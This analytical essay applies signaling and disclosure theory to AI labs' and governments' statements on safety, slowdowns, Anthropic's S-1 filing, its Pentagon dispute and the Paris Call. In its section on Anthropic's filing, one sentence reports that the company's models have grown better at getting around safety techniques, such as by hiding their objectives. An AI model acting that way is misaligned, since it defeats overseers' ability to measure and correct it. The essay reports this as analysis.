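The warning that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" got the most attention. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, sets it beside Amodei's public estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity. Once the chief executive had given that estimate in public, lawyers could hardly leave the risk out, so a company that believed the warning and one that used it as advertising would both have included it. The State of AI, a news site, argues that the warning matters because Anthropic made it under legal liability, whereas it had risked little by writing essays on the subject. That would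 be a good argument if Anthropic had never mentioned the risk before.

Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays the danger down compared with what the company says elsewhere. It mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend, as a fairly ordinary engineering matter. The change in tone doesn't show whether Anthropic's leaders are less worried than their essays suggest or the company toned down the danger because it was trying to sell shares.

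Statements about what has already happened are more useful. In 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle Securities and Exchange Commission charges that it had described misuse of user data as merely possible when it already knew of a case. Lawyers therefore choose carefully between "may" and "has". In its filing, Anthropic states as fact that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. According to Nolan, it also states that the models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, such as by hiding their objectives. But it says only that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result". Anthropic would find it hard to take back the first two statements if a regulator asked to put inspectors inside the lab.

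Mowshowitz also reads the filing as committing Anthropic to let outside evaluators work inside the company, but to slow down only if the whole industry does. Some investors would have preferred to hear that no slowdown was coming, and some policymakers would have liked Anthropic to say it would go first. A position that disappoints both groups is more likely to be one the company would actually accept.

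The law sometimes determines a statement's tone. Anthropic (2026) used a few flat sentences to announce on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft filing, under a securities rule that limits what such notices may contain. The remark that the filing "gives us the option to go public" follows a legal template, so it isn't evidence of hesitation. Securities law also restricts what companies may say around an offering, so silence then may mean very little.

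### Remarks that competitors can hear

Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict competition. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act against a company that only invites a competitor to make such an agreement, even if the competitor never answers and the invitation is public.

In 2004 Valassis Communications and News America Marketing were the only two American publishers of the coupon booklets in Sunday newspapers, and a price war had driven their prices down. On a call with stock analysts that July, the chief executive of Valassis said that the company would stop trying to win back market share and would raise its prices, but would return to the price war if News America kept going after its customers. The FTC charged that this was an invitation to collude and that investors had no need for such detail. Valassis settled in 2006 by agreeing to an order not to do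 it again. The FTC didn't allege that News America had accepted the invitation.

Valassis could have told investors that it hoped for higher prices, but it got into trouble for telling a rival what it would do and what would follow if the rival didn't go along. Analysts learn the most about a negotiating position from conditional statements like that, but a lab's lawyers would probably delete one such as "We will slow down by three months if you do, and resume if you don't." Public statements about a slowdown are therefore likely to be vaguer than the positions behind them. A lab that asks the government to require a slowdown may also be willing to agree to one directly with its rivals, but asking the government is legally safer.

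In his September essay, Amodei acknowledged the problem and asked the government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an antitrust exemption. On September 18 the four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they argue that the companies agreed to coordinate a slowdown, largely through the essay and the September 12 replies, and that this would make paid subscriptions less valuable.

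Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'* reports that the subscribers accept each company's right to slow down on its own, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that they don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Their case depends on an agreement among the companies. Only the FTC can bring the kind of case it brought against Valassis, so private plaintiffs can't win by showing that Amodei invited rivals to slow down. The companies can answer that executives who praise an essay have not agreed to anything.

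SpaceXAI tried to split off the claims against it and invoked arbitration. The subscribers opposed this on October 27 (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*), and by November 16 the judge had refused to separate the company from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That ruling leaves open whether the four companies made an agreement.

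The suit showed that the legal risk behind Amodei's request for a waiver was real. Before the suit, a cynic could have called the request an excuse for not slowing down. Even when the risk is real, a company could still be glad to have a reason not to slow down.

The suit also makes later wording harder to interpret. If a lab dropped a phrase such as "together with other labs" from its statements after September 18, it might have lost interest in a joint slowdown, or its lawyers might have removed the phrase. If lawyers would delete the phrase half the time whatever the company wanted, its absence is evidence of lost interest with a likelihood ratio of at most 2.

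## Weighing what a statement costs and whether conduct matches it

After identifying a statement's audience, the analyst asks what an insincere sender would have lost by making it. Suppose a lab promises a regulator that it will not release its next model until outside testers have cleared it. If a lab that planned to break the promise would have made it just as readily, the regulator learns nothing from it.

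*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways for a leader to make a threat or promise believable. A leader ties hands by making a statement that will bring a penalty, such as public anger at home, if the leader goes back on it. A leader sinks costs by spending money up front, for example to mobilize troops, that is gone whatever happens afterwards. An AI lab's chief executive could tie the company's hands by making a promise on television, or sink costs by paying for a testing center.

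Suppose the regulator's trust is worth $10 million to the lab. If breaking the promise would cost $4 million in lost customers, a lab that plans to break it still gains $6 million by making it. If breaking it would cost $12 million, only a lab that plans to keep the promise will make it.

The testing center costs a sincere lab and an insincere one the same amount, so building it is informative only if the sincere lab has more to gain from being believed. If an insincere lab expects to be caught within months, the regulator's trust may be worth only $6 million to it. Only the sincere lab would then find an $8 million center worth building.

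In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tying their hands makes war more likely. Fearon admitted that real leaders do not always behave as the model predicts. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) gives one possible reason. Mobilizing troops sinks costs but also ties hands, because it raises the chance of winning a war, and bluffing becomes possible when one act does both.

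Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026) note in *Designing Signals for Deterrence* that many studies find some public penalty for backing down, but there is much less evidence that the penalty is usually large enough to keep a leader from doing so. In their model, a small penalty can be worse than none. Leaders who would back down if challenged still bluff, so the other side sometimes mistakes a real threat for a bluff, defies it, and ends up at war.

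Sawada and colleagues propose that a state commit in advance to a rule linking its resolve to visible actions. The American DEFCON system, which ties threat levels to prearranged military alerts, is close to such a rule. During the Cuban missile crisis, the alert was using up large amounts of spare parts, but Defense Secretary Robert McNamara warned that the Soviets would notice at once if its level fell. Under this kind of rule, an act that uses many resources can signal a lack of resolve. If a state is usually resolute, it may use the fewest resources by acting only when it is not. The analyst therefore has to know the rule before interpreting the act.

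### Four kinds of cost

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, the political scientist Kai Quek points out that Fearon's two signals differ in two ways at once: whether the sender bears the cost now or later, and whether the cost depends on what the sender does next. Combining these distinctions gives four kinds of cost. The 2023 CSET brief by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applies all four to AI.

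| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Effect of keeping its word | AI example from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | The sender pays nothing | A public commitment to test AI models |
| Sunk | Now | None | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment | Later | None | Long-running checks on AI systems, or accounting for the chips in data centers |
| Reducible | Now | The sender recovers some of the cost | Investment in AI models that people can interpret more easily |

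Reducible costs are the least familiar kind. In October 1962 Soviet military intelligence reported an order to prepare American hospitals for casualties. Quek lists this among the reports Nikita Khrushchev received just before he wrote proposing a peaceful settlement. A government that expects to fight will need the hospital beds anyway and is only paying for them early, whereas a bluffing government wastes the money.

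Some of CSET's examples fit the categories loosely. An interpretable model is useful to a lab whether or not the lab keeps its promises, so the lab recovers its investment either way. A better example would be a lab that promises to admit inspectors and then builds secure rooms and software for them, because the rooms are worth little without inspections. CSET also counts licensing requirements as a sunk cost, but companies would pay most of it, so the requirements show how much opposition a government will tolerate more than how much it will spend.

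Most real signals combine several kinds of cost. When the United States builds a nuclear base in an ally's country, construction is a sunk cost and upkeep is an installment cost, which Quek estimates at about $260 million a year for one NATO base. An ally that doubts Washington will keep paying for decades will discount the later payments. An AI company's ten-year pledge to fund safety research deserves the same discount, because next year's managers can cancel it.

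A statement can also harm its sender's interests in ways the sender didn't intend. CSET gives the example of the American government's talk of "democratic AI", which shows commitment to certain values but may alienate partners who don't share them and invites charges of hypocrisy. An analyst who assumed that Washington had knowingly accepted these risks would overestimate its commitment.

### Experiments on whether people believe costly signals

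Quek tested the four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. All of them read that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each then read about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly", and rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost (2) | High cost (10) |
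|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

High sunk, tied-hands and reducible costs each made the threat more believable than no cost did. The paper's abstract extends this to installment costs, but that difference could be chance (p = 0.147). Low costs helped only when they were reducible. For the other three kinds, low-cost ratings were slightly below no-cost ratings, though these differences could also be chance. Fearon conjectured that a half-hearted gesture can suggest a lack of resolve. By that logic, a lab worth hundreds of billions of dollars that gives $1 million to a safety fund may gain no credibility.

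Reducible costs produced the largest gain, 1.84 points against 0.85 for sunk costs, but much of that gain comes from a low starting point. The threat with no cost attached was the same in all four experiments, yet its rating ranged from 3.11 to 4.45 depending on how the researcher phrased it. Participants in the tied-hands experiment read that X would "pay a cost of 0 if X fulfills its threat", and some may have taken this to mean that X would lose little by going to war. The experiments are better evidence that cost matters within each kind of signal than that one kind is more effective than another.

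*Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) reports a survey experiment on members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Both tied hands and sunk costs affected how legislators and the public judged a country's resolve. But the legislators differed a good deal in how credible they found the signals. Their general outlook on foreign policy explained the differences, while their military and political experience did not. Two veteran analysts may therefore disagree about a signal because one is more hawkish, and should compare their starting probabilities before arguing about the evidence.

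*How Do Observers Assess Resolve?* (Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo, 2019) found that Americans judged a country's resolve largely by its capabilities, stakes, signals and past actions. These Americans also thought democracies less resolved than autocracies, as did a group of elite decision makers. If foreign officials share this view, they may take an American threat over AI less seriously than an equally costly Chinese one.

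All of these studies measured what people believe when they see a costly signal, not whether those beliefs are correct. In an earlier set of games that Quek ran with real incentives, senders with more reason to stand firm were more likely to pay for a signal, so the signal was informative. But receivers gave in equally often with or without it.

### Why AI might free a government from its promises

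Patell and Guest consider an American promise not to use a decisive AI advantage to threaten rivals' survival. Such an advantage would let the United States get its way in any contest and keep that position indefinitely. They doubt that such an advantage is possible, but fear of one might lead a rival to attack first.

Besides the risk that later leaders will abandon the promise, they see a problem with the penalty for breaking it, which depends on others' power to punish. A state with a decisive advantage might no longer care about trade, allies or its reputation.

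In a simplified version of their model, an aggressive government would gain 100 by dominating its rival, while a restrained one would gain nothing. The rival would lose 100 if dominated, but if it attacks first, each side loses 40.

The rival can't use sunk costs to tell the two governments apart, because the aggressive one can match any payment the restrained one is willing to make. A restrained government would pay up to 40 to avoid a war in which it would lose 40. An aggressive government would pay up to 140, because it would avoid the war and gain the 100 as well. The testing center was informative because the sincere lab had more to gain from being believed than an insincere one, but here the insincere government has more to gain.

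Tying one's hands can work if the penalty for breaking the promise is large enough. With a penalty of 30, the aggressive government makes the promise, waits, breaks it and comes out 70 ahead. With a penalty of 100 or more, it keeps its word. Both governments then make the same promise, so the rival still can't tell which one it faces, but it no longer needs to because either would keep the promise. However, a penalty that amounts to 100 today might amount to only 10 for a government that has powerful AI.

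The argument is strongest when the rival is certain that the advantage is coming. Suppose instead that the rival thinks there is an 80% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, an 80% chance that the United States would get it, and an 80% chance that it would then use it. The rival's chance of being dominated is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. If it loses 40 by attacking and 100 by being dominated, it attacks when that chance is above 40%. An imperfect pledge that lowers the last probability from 80% to 60% reduces the chance of being dominated to about 38%, so the rival doesn't attack. This is why Patell and Guest still think restraint is worth pursuing.

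The model also assumes that an aggressive government can wait. A president with two years left in office may expect a successor to benefit from the advantage, and would then give up much less to preserve it. In that case, a large sunk cost might be informative.

The period from 1945 to 1949 is a partial test. Only the United States had nuclear weapons then, and it did not use them to destroy the Soviet Union. But it had few bombs for most of that time, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe, so the American advantage was never decisive. The Soviet Union was not reassured and raced to build its own bomb.

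### Promises that would be harder to break

Patell and Guest suggest that the United States combine several measures, none of which would be enough alone. Regular diplomacy would let rivals see whether American aims were changing. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that define how an AI system should behave. The president could appoint officials with a record of restraint, and Congress could demand more information about secret weapons programs and any plan to strike first.

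How much such laws would constrain a government depends on their details. A 2014 war powers bill, which never passed, covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An AI-enabled first strike might be over in a day and involve no soldiers. The rules on covert action also have gaps, since in extraordinary circumstances the president can limit notice to eight members of Congress. When a government announces a new limit on itself, an analyst should check whether it would cover the most worrying act.

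These measures can also backfire. A new rule for AI-designed weapons might lead rivals to think that such weapons are nearly ready.

Patell and Guest also describe mechanisms that they consider speculative and far outside current policy. In one, the United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if Washington broke its word. This is a reducible cost, because Washington can keep using the chips only if it keeps its promise. But nobody knows how many chips would be enough, and a state with powerful AI might take them back by force.

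Another idea is weapons that can fire only after an attack. Rivals would have to be sure that the weapons worked that way and that America had few others, and either side might try to fool the sensors. A third is an automatic penalty, such as cutting power to military data centers after a first strike. Patell and Guest compare this with the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, under which UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used that clause in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, but Russia and China refused to recognize them, which shows that even an automatic penalty needs governments to enforce it.

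An analyst can apply the same test to companies by asking whether the penalty for breaking a promise would still hurt a company that had got what it was competing for. For example, a lab might promise to share its profits once it has built superhuman AI. By then, its customers, staff and regulators may need the lab more than it needs them, which would make it harder for them to punish the lab for breaking its promise.

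### What became of AI companies' pledges

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on subjects such as security testing, protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model) and labeling AI-generated content. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed about its conduct. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was only a little above half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero.

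The scores measure how far outsiders could check the promises. A zero doesn't mean that a company leaves its weights unguarded, since firms have good reason to keep security details private. But outsiders couldn't check most of the promises on weight security, so a company could have ignored that commitment without consequence.

OpenAI made a more specific promise in July 2023. It said that over the next four years it would spend 20% of the computing power it had secured to date on superalignment, its effort to control AI systems much smarter than people. Both leaders of the superalignment team left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had at times struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for it and had never given the team close to 20%.

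The promise looked firm because it had a number and a deadline. But only OpenAI could see how it divided its computing power, and outsiders learned of the problem because employees resigned and talked. The phrase "secured to date" also fixed the amount at its July 2023 level, so it would have become a small share of OpenAI's computing power even if the company had delivered all of it.

Promises to pause were supposed to be even firmer because they appeared in published frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic's 2023 framework committed the company to pausing training if its safety measures could not keep up with its models' abilities. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced its framework with one that dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan,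 its chief science officer, told *Time* that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop by itself.

According to *Time*, Anthropic retained a narrower promise to delay development if its leaders both considered the company to be leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe significant. The company itself judges whether these conditions are met. It would also have to keep the promise when rivals had the least power to hurt it, the weakness Patell and Guest describe in governments' promises.

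Analysts could still learn about Anthropic's negotiating position from the change. A company that expects to stay at the frontier has little reason to promise a pause that would bind nobody else, so the revision made it less likely that Anthropic would pause alone. It hardly changed the likelihood that Anthropic would pause together with others. The old promise had constrained the company only weakly, since it could rewrite the framework and the penalty was criticism. OpenAI and Google had faced similar criticism for deleting their pledges on military use.

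### Checking conduct

An analyst can also compare a lab's promises with the indices in its routine conduct, though each kind can mislead.

Training runs are the most direct evidence of whether a lab is slowing down. Outsiders can't see the runs, but they can see data center construction, chip orders and electricity contracts. These show how much computing power a lab expects to have, but not how the lab will use it. A lab could halt a training run and use the same chips to serve paying customers. A gap between model releases is also ambiguous, since a lab that has run short of chips looks much like one that has chosen to wait.

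Readers need to compare a lab's spending on safety with what it would have spent anyway. Patell and Guest make this point about research on getting AI systems to follow their specifications. Developers want that for commercial reasons, because customers don't buy products that ignore instructions, so paying for the research is weak evidence of restraint. Funding something that benefits only outsiders, such as access for independent testers who may publish bad news, is better evidence.

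Lobbying records are of limited help in checking whether a lab acts on its stated position. Companies that lobby Congress must file quarterly reports listing how much they spent and which subjects or bills they discussed, but they don't have to disclose which side they took. If a lab says it supports a licensing bill and its report lists the bill, the listing has a likelihood ratio of about 1, because the lab would also list the bill if it were lobbying against it. The lab can also let a trade association oppose the bill on its behalf.

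Documents that show what a company asked for are much better. In 2023 *Time* published papers, obtained through freedom of information requests, that OpenAI had given to European officials. In them, the company argued that its general-purpose systems should not count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, while its chief executive was publicly calling for regulation. These positions aren't strictly contradictory, because a company can want some rules and oppose others. But anyone who had heard only the speeches would have overestimated what OpenAI was willing to accept. Bills that a company drafts itself, such as the one Anthropic circulated in Congress in 2026, are similarly useful.

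Contracts show what two parties have already accepted, but their published values can overstate actual spending. The $200 million figure for the Pentagon's 2025 awards to four labs is a spending ceiling, and the department may have spent far less.

A lab's sales team may be bidding for military work while its policy team promises caution, so analysts should give more weight to conduct that the chief executive must have approved, such as turning down a major customer.

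### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, which would have ended Anthropic's limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Before the deadline, officials threatened to cancel Anthropic's contract and label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of military systems. Anthropic publicly refused on February 26, 2026, two days after dropping its promise to pause. The president banned federal use of Claude the next day, and the Pentagon went ahead with the designation.

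The contract itself was a modest loss. Its $200 million ceiling was about 1.4% of the $14 billion in annualized revenue that Anthropic reported that month. The designation was a much bigger threat, because other companies that work for the military might have to stop using Claude. Anthropic's executives later told a court that the government's actions could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

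One reading is that Anthropic took a loss to uphold a principle. It knew about the threats before it refused and could not know how customers would react. It could also have accepted the Pentagon's wording and relied on existing law, as other labs did.

The other reading is that Anthropic refused in order to strengthen its brand. It sells itself as the careful AI company, and many of its researchers joined for that reason, so giving in might have led some of them to leave. Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps within days of the refusal. That doesn't reveal the motive, though, since a company acting on principle would have benefited too.

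Suppose the analyst starts by considering it equally likely that the lab held the limits on principle, to protect its brand, or only as posturing. Under those threats, a lab might have refused 90% of the time if it was acting on principle, 60% if it was protecting its brand and 10% if it was posturing. After the refusal, the probabilities are about 56% for principle, 38% for brand and 6% for posturing. The threats were serious enough that refusing makes posturing unlikely, but the refusal is much weaker evidence for distinguishing principle from brand.

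Whether Anthropic is acting on principle or protecting its brand affects predictions of what it would accept mainly if public opinion changes. Unlike a principled lab, one protecting its brand would drop its limits on autonomous weapons once its customers stopped caring about the issue. A better test would be whether Anthropic enforces the same limits on a customer that gets no public attention.

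Anthropic also gave different kinds of reasons for its two limits. Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defense but that current AI was not reliable enough for them, and that the company had offered to help with research on reliability. That limit could therefore change as the technology improved. He objected to mass domestic surveillance as incompatible with democratic values, and better technology would not remove that objection.

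The dispute is still in the courts. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that a federal court in California ruled in August that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on October 13, and the ruling still stood as of mid-November.

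The refusal has thus become an installment cost, which Anthropic incurs for as long as the designation lasts. The longer it keeps both limits, the less likely it is to be posturing. If it offered to give up one of them to have the designation lifted, analysts would learn which limit it valued less and roughly how much it valued that limit.

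## Reading silence

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in public, so analysts had a statement to read. Often they have none, because a lab hasn't published an expected report or a government hasn't answered a proposal. Whether that silence is informative depends mostly on whether the party had something to say and a reason to say it.

### Why keeping quiet can look bad

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the basic argument in 1981, Grossman in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News*. Suppose a lab has tested the safeguards on its new model, and the result lies between 0 (worst) and 1 (best), with every value equally likely. The lab wants outsiders to think as well of the model as possible. It can publish the result or say nothing, but it can't publish a false result because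 outsiders would check.

If outsiders assume that a silent lab has an average result of 0.5, every lab with a better result will publish. The remaining labs then average 0.25, so every lab above 0.25 publishes too. The average falls to 0.125, and so on, until only a lab with the worst possible result has nothing to gain by publishing.

This works only if publishing does the lab no harm. If the harm is equivalent to 0.1, perhaps because rivals learn something from the report, labs with results below 0.2 stay silent, and the average result among silent labs is 0.1. If the harm is 0.3, labs with results below 0.6 stay silent, so a silent lab may have a fairly good result.

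The argument also applies only to facts that others can check. Nobody can check the minimum a government would accept in a negotiation, so a government admits nothing by refusing to state it. But it may also be silent about something checkable that bears on its position, such as whether any office is ready to receive incident reports.

### When the party may have nothing to disclose

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), Ronald Dye dropped the assumption that outsiders know a party has the relevant information. A lab that is silent about a test may never have run it, and it usually can't prove that it didn't. A lab with bad results can therefore stay silent and look the same as a lab with no results.

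Suppose 1,000 labs each have a 50% chance of having a result, and results are spread evenly between 0 and 1. About 500 labs have no result and stay silent, and outsiders' best guess for each of them is 0.5. The others publish only if their result is higher than the value outsiders assign to a silent lab, which works out to 0.41. About 207 labs have results below that and stay silent, and their results average 0.207. The average for all 707 silent labs is (500 × 0.5 + 207 × 0.207) / 707, or 0.41, which matches the value outsiders assign.

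In general, if *s* is the square root of the chance that the party has no facts, silence implies an average of *s*/(1 + *s*).

| Chance that the party has the facts | Average value that silence implies | Share of silent parties that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 90% |

If there is a 50% chance that a lab has the facts, silence is only slightly bad news and most silent labs are hiding nothing, but at 90% most silent labs are hiding something. An analyst can therefore learn a lot by finding out whether the lab has the facts, for example from a contract with an outside tester or a published policy of testing every model before release.

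### Do people draw the inference?

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game. A sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and could show it to a guesser or stay silent, but could not lie. The guesser then guessed the number. The sender earned more for a higher guess, and the guesser earned more for an accurate one. If everyone reasoned as Grossman and Milgrom describe, silence would mean a 1.

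Senders showed good numbers and hid bad ones, and many guessers were not skeptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. Senders' predictions of the guesses were accurate on average, so hiding a low number was often sensible. If senders hide every 1 and 2, the hidden numbers average 1.5. A guesser who infers nothing from silence will guess 3, so a sender with a 2 does better by hiding it.

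People who read lab announcements seldom find out what a silent lab was holding back, so they are more like the players who got no feedback. Someone who reads statements for a living may make the opposite mistake and treat every omission as meaningful.

### Was a statement due?

Institutions are silent about almost everything, so before interpreting a silence, the analyst has to establish that a rule, a promise or the institution's own habits gave reason to expect a statement.

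An analyst can count how often a party has stayed silent in the past, and that rate limits the likelihood ratio just as the rate of accidental omissions does. If the foreign ministry of the invented government has answered 18 of the last 20 foreign proposals on AI within a week, its silence about an offer on incident notification can have a ratio of up to 10. If it had answered only two of the 20, the ratio couldn't exceed about 1.1, and the analyst should ignore the silence. Summit readouts also create an expectation, since both sides usually publish one and a topic in one may be missing from the other.

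The next step is to look for an innocent reason.

| Innocent reason | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Quiet period before a share offering | See whether the company has filed to go public, and whether it has kept publishing similar material since |
| Litigation | Look up the court docket, and see whether the silence began with the suit and covers only its subject |
| Classification | Look for traces in budgets, audits and legislators' questions |
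| Non-disclosure terms | See whether everyone under the same terms is silent, and what they say after a release |
| No settled position | See whether different offices contradict one another, or whether a review is under way |

Companies can overuse a securities offering as an excuse for silence. Securities law restricts what they say around an offering, but it generally lets them keep publishing the kind of factual material they already issued for customers. Anthropic filed confidentially in June 2026, and its chief executive still published an essay on slowing AI development in September. The offering would therefore not explain any silence from Anthropic about AI policy in those months very well.

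Non-disclosure terms are harder to spot because they may themselves be secret. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize the company, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI then said it would release former employees from the terms. Because of these agreements, former employees' silence was not good evidence that they were content with the company.

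### Muted coverage in Beijing, early 2025

President Trump announced a first round of new tariffs on China on February 1, 2025. Beijing answered with moderate tariffs and export controls on five metals. In *More Method than Madness*, the political scientist Pei (2025) found that *People's Daily* was relatively muted about the dispute in February and March and ran no Zhong Sheng commentaries on it. Pei takes the lack of a propaganda campaign as a sign that Chinese leaders did not want to close off a compromise.

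A commentary was arguably to be expected, because the column had repeatedly attacked American tariffs in the trade war of 2018 and 2019. Pei calls Zhong Sheng the paper's most authoritative voice, but Godwin and Miller rank such articles lower. A lower rank would make the silence more noticeable, because editorials are so rare that a missing one means little, whereas there must be some reason when a column that comments freely stops.

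On April 2 Trump announced a further 34% tariff on Chinese goods. Two days later China matched it and restricted exports of seven rare earths, and by April 12 the US rate stood at 145% and the Chinese rate at 125%. *People's Daily* ran 14 Zhong Sheng commentaries between April 5 and May 13, about one every three days. After the two governments announced on May 7 that they would hold talks in Geneva, the column began to praise dialogue, and a truce followed within a week.

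Reading the silence as "room for compromise" could mean two things, and only one was correct. An analyst who concluded in March that Beijing would accept a deal was proved right by mid-May, but one who concluded that Beijing would put up with another tariff increase was proved wrong within two days.

Pei was also writing in August, when the truce was already known. He himself says Chinese leaders did not yet know what Trump wanted. A government that is still undecided would also keep its newspapers quiet, and could later either fight or compromise. On April 10 Beijing released a long white paper on trade that Pei thinks must have taken weeks to draft, so officials were probably preparing for a fight while the newspaper said little. The moderate size of the February tariffs already showed that Beijing was holding back, and the muted coverage added only a little evidence of this.

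The paper went much longer without criticizing Trump personally. Throughout the dispute, official media blamed the American government instead. Pei thinks this was most likely a decision at the top to protect future talks between the two presidents, who spoke by phone on June 5. With so many articles, an accident is very unlikely. An analyst should still check whether the paper normally names foreign presidents when it attacks their policies. If it doesn't, this was only its usual wording.

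### Late and missing safety reports

Disclosure theory fits labs' safety reports better than newspaper columns, because the reports contain facts that others can at least partly check and because the labs promised to publish them. In the 2023 White House commitments, companies agreed to publish reports on significant new public models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a safety report. xAI, which had signed similar commitments in Seoul in 2024, released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card about six weeks later.

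Each company could offer an excuse. Google had labeled its release experimental. OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, implying that no report was due. But OpenAI decides which of its models count as frontier, which weakens the argument.

If a lab's frontier safety framework requires tests before release, the lab can't easily claim that it had nothing to disclose when it releases a model without a safety report. Either it has unpublished results or it broke the framework. Both reflect badly on how it treats its promises, although a late report may only mean that the release date was fixed and the paperwork wasn't finished.

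Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a lab would accept a law requiring a safety report on the day of every release. Labs that would accept it might miss a promised report 10% of the time, and labs that would not might miss one 30% of the time. One missing report then lowers the probability of acceptance to 25%. The 30% could be too high, though. A lab that rushes a model out because its rivals are doing the same might welcome a law that slowed all of them equally, so its lateness would reflect competition more than opposition to the law.

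Since January 2026, California has required developers of frontier models to publish a report by the time they release a new model. A missing report is now much stronger evidence than it was in 2025, because the lab risks a penalty. A report published on time has become weaker evidence, because a reluctant lab will publish one too.

### Who did not sign the Paris Call

On November 9, 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting, partly by video, that produced a declaration on advanced AI. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) promises a common framework for evaluating frontier models. Developers also promise to disclose known risks and build in ways to shut models down. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

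Published lists of the signatories disagree, so the first step is to check who was really absent. Stanciuc counts six governments as signatories: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), on the Dutch government's website, Government.nl, lists nine, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. According to *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*, a report by the German news agency dpa-AFX, the French presidency named eight other governments as participants but only five of them as signatories. Those eight and France are the same nine governments on the Dutch list, so the Dutch page may have copied the list of participants.

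If the shorter list is right, the absences of Britain and Japan are the ones worth interpreting, because their leaders were at the meeting and could have signed. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed afterwards that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. Japan may therefore want technical cooperation without a common rule. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted AI at the forefront of the G20 in 2027, when Britain will chair it, so his government may prefer a forum it leads.

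The American absence was almost certain beforehand. The United States had also stayed out of the declaration at the Paris summit of February 2025, reportedly because the text stressed multilateralism and mentioned diversity and the environment, according to *France’s AI Action Summit*, by the think tank CSIS. In the autumn of 2026, France proposed a G7 group to test advanced models and share information about incidents. Washington declined to join the other six members in a statement and asked them to wait for its own assessment, according to UA.News' *US rejects France’s G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026), which summarizes a Politico Europe report. An anonymous White House representative called the proposal vaguely defined and worried about bureaucracy.

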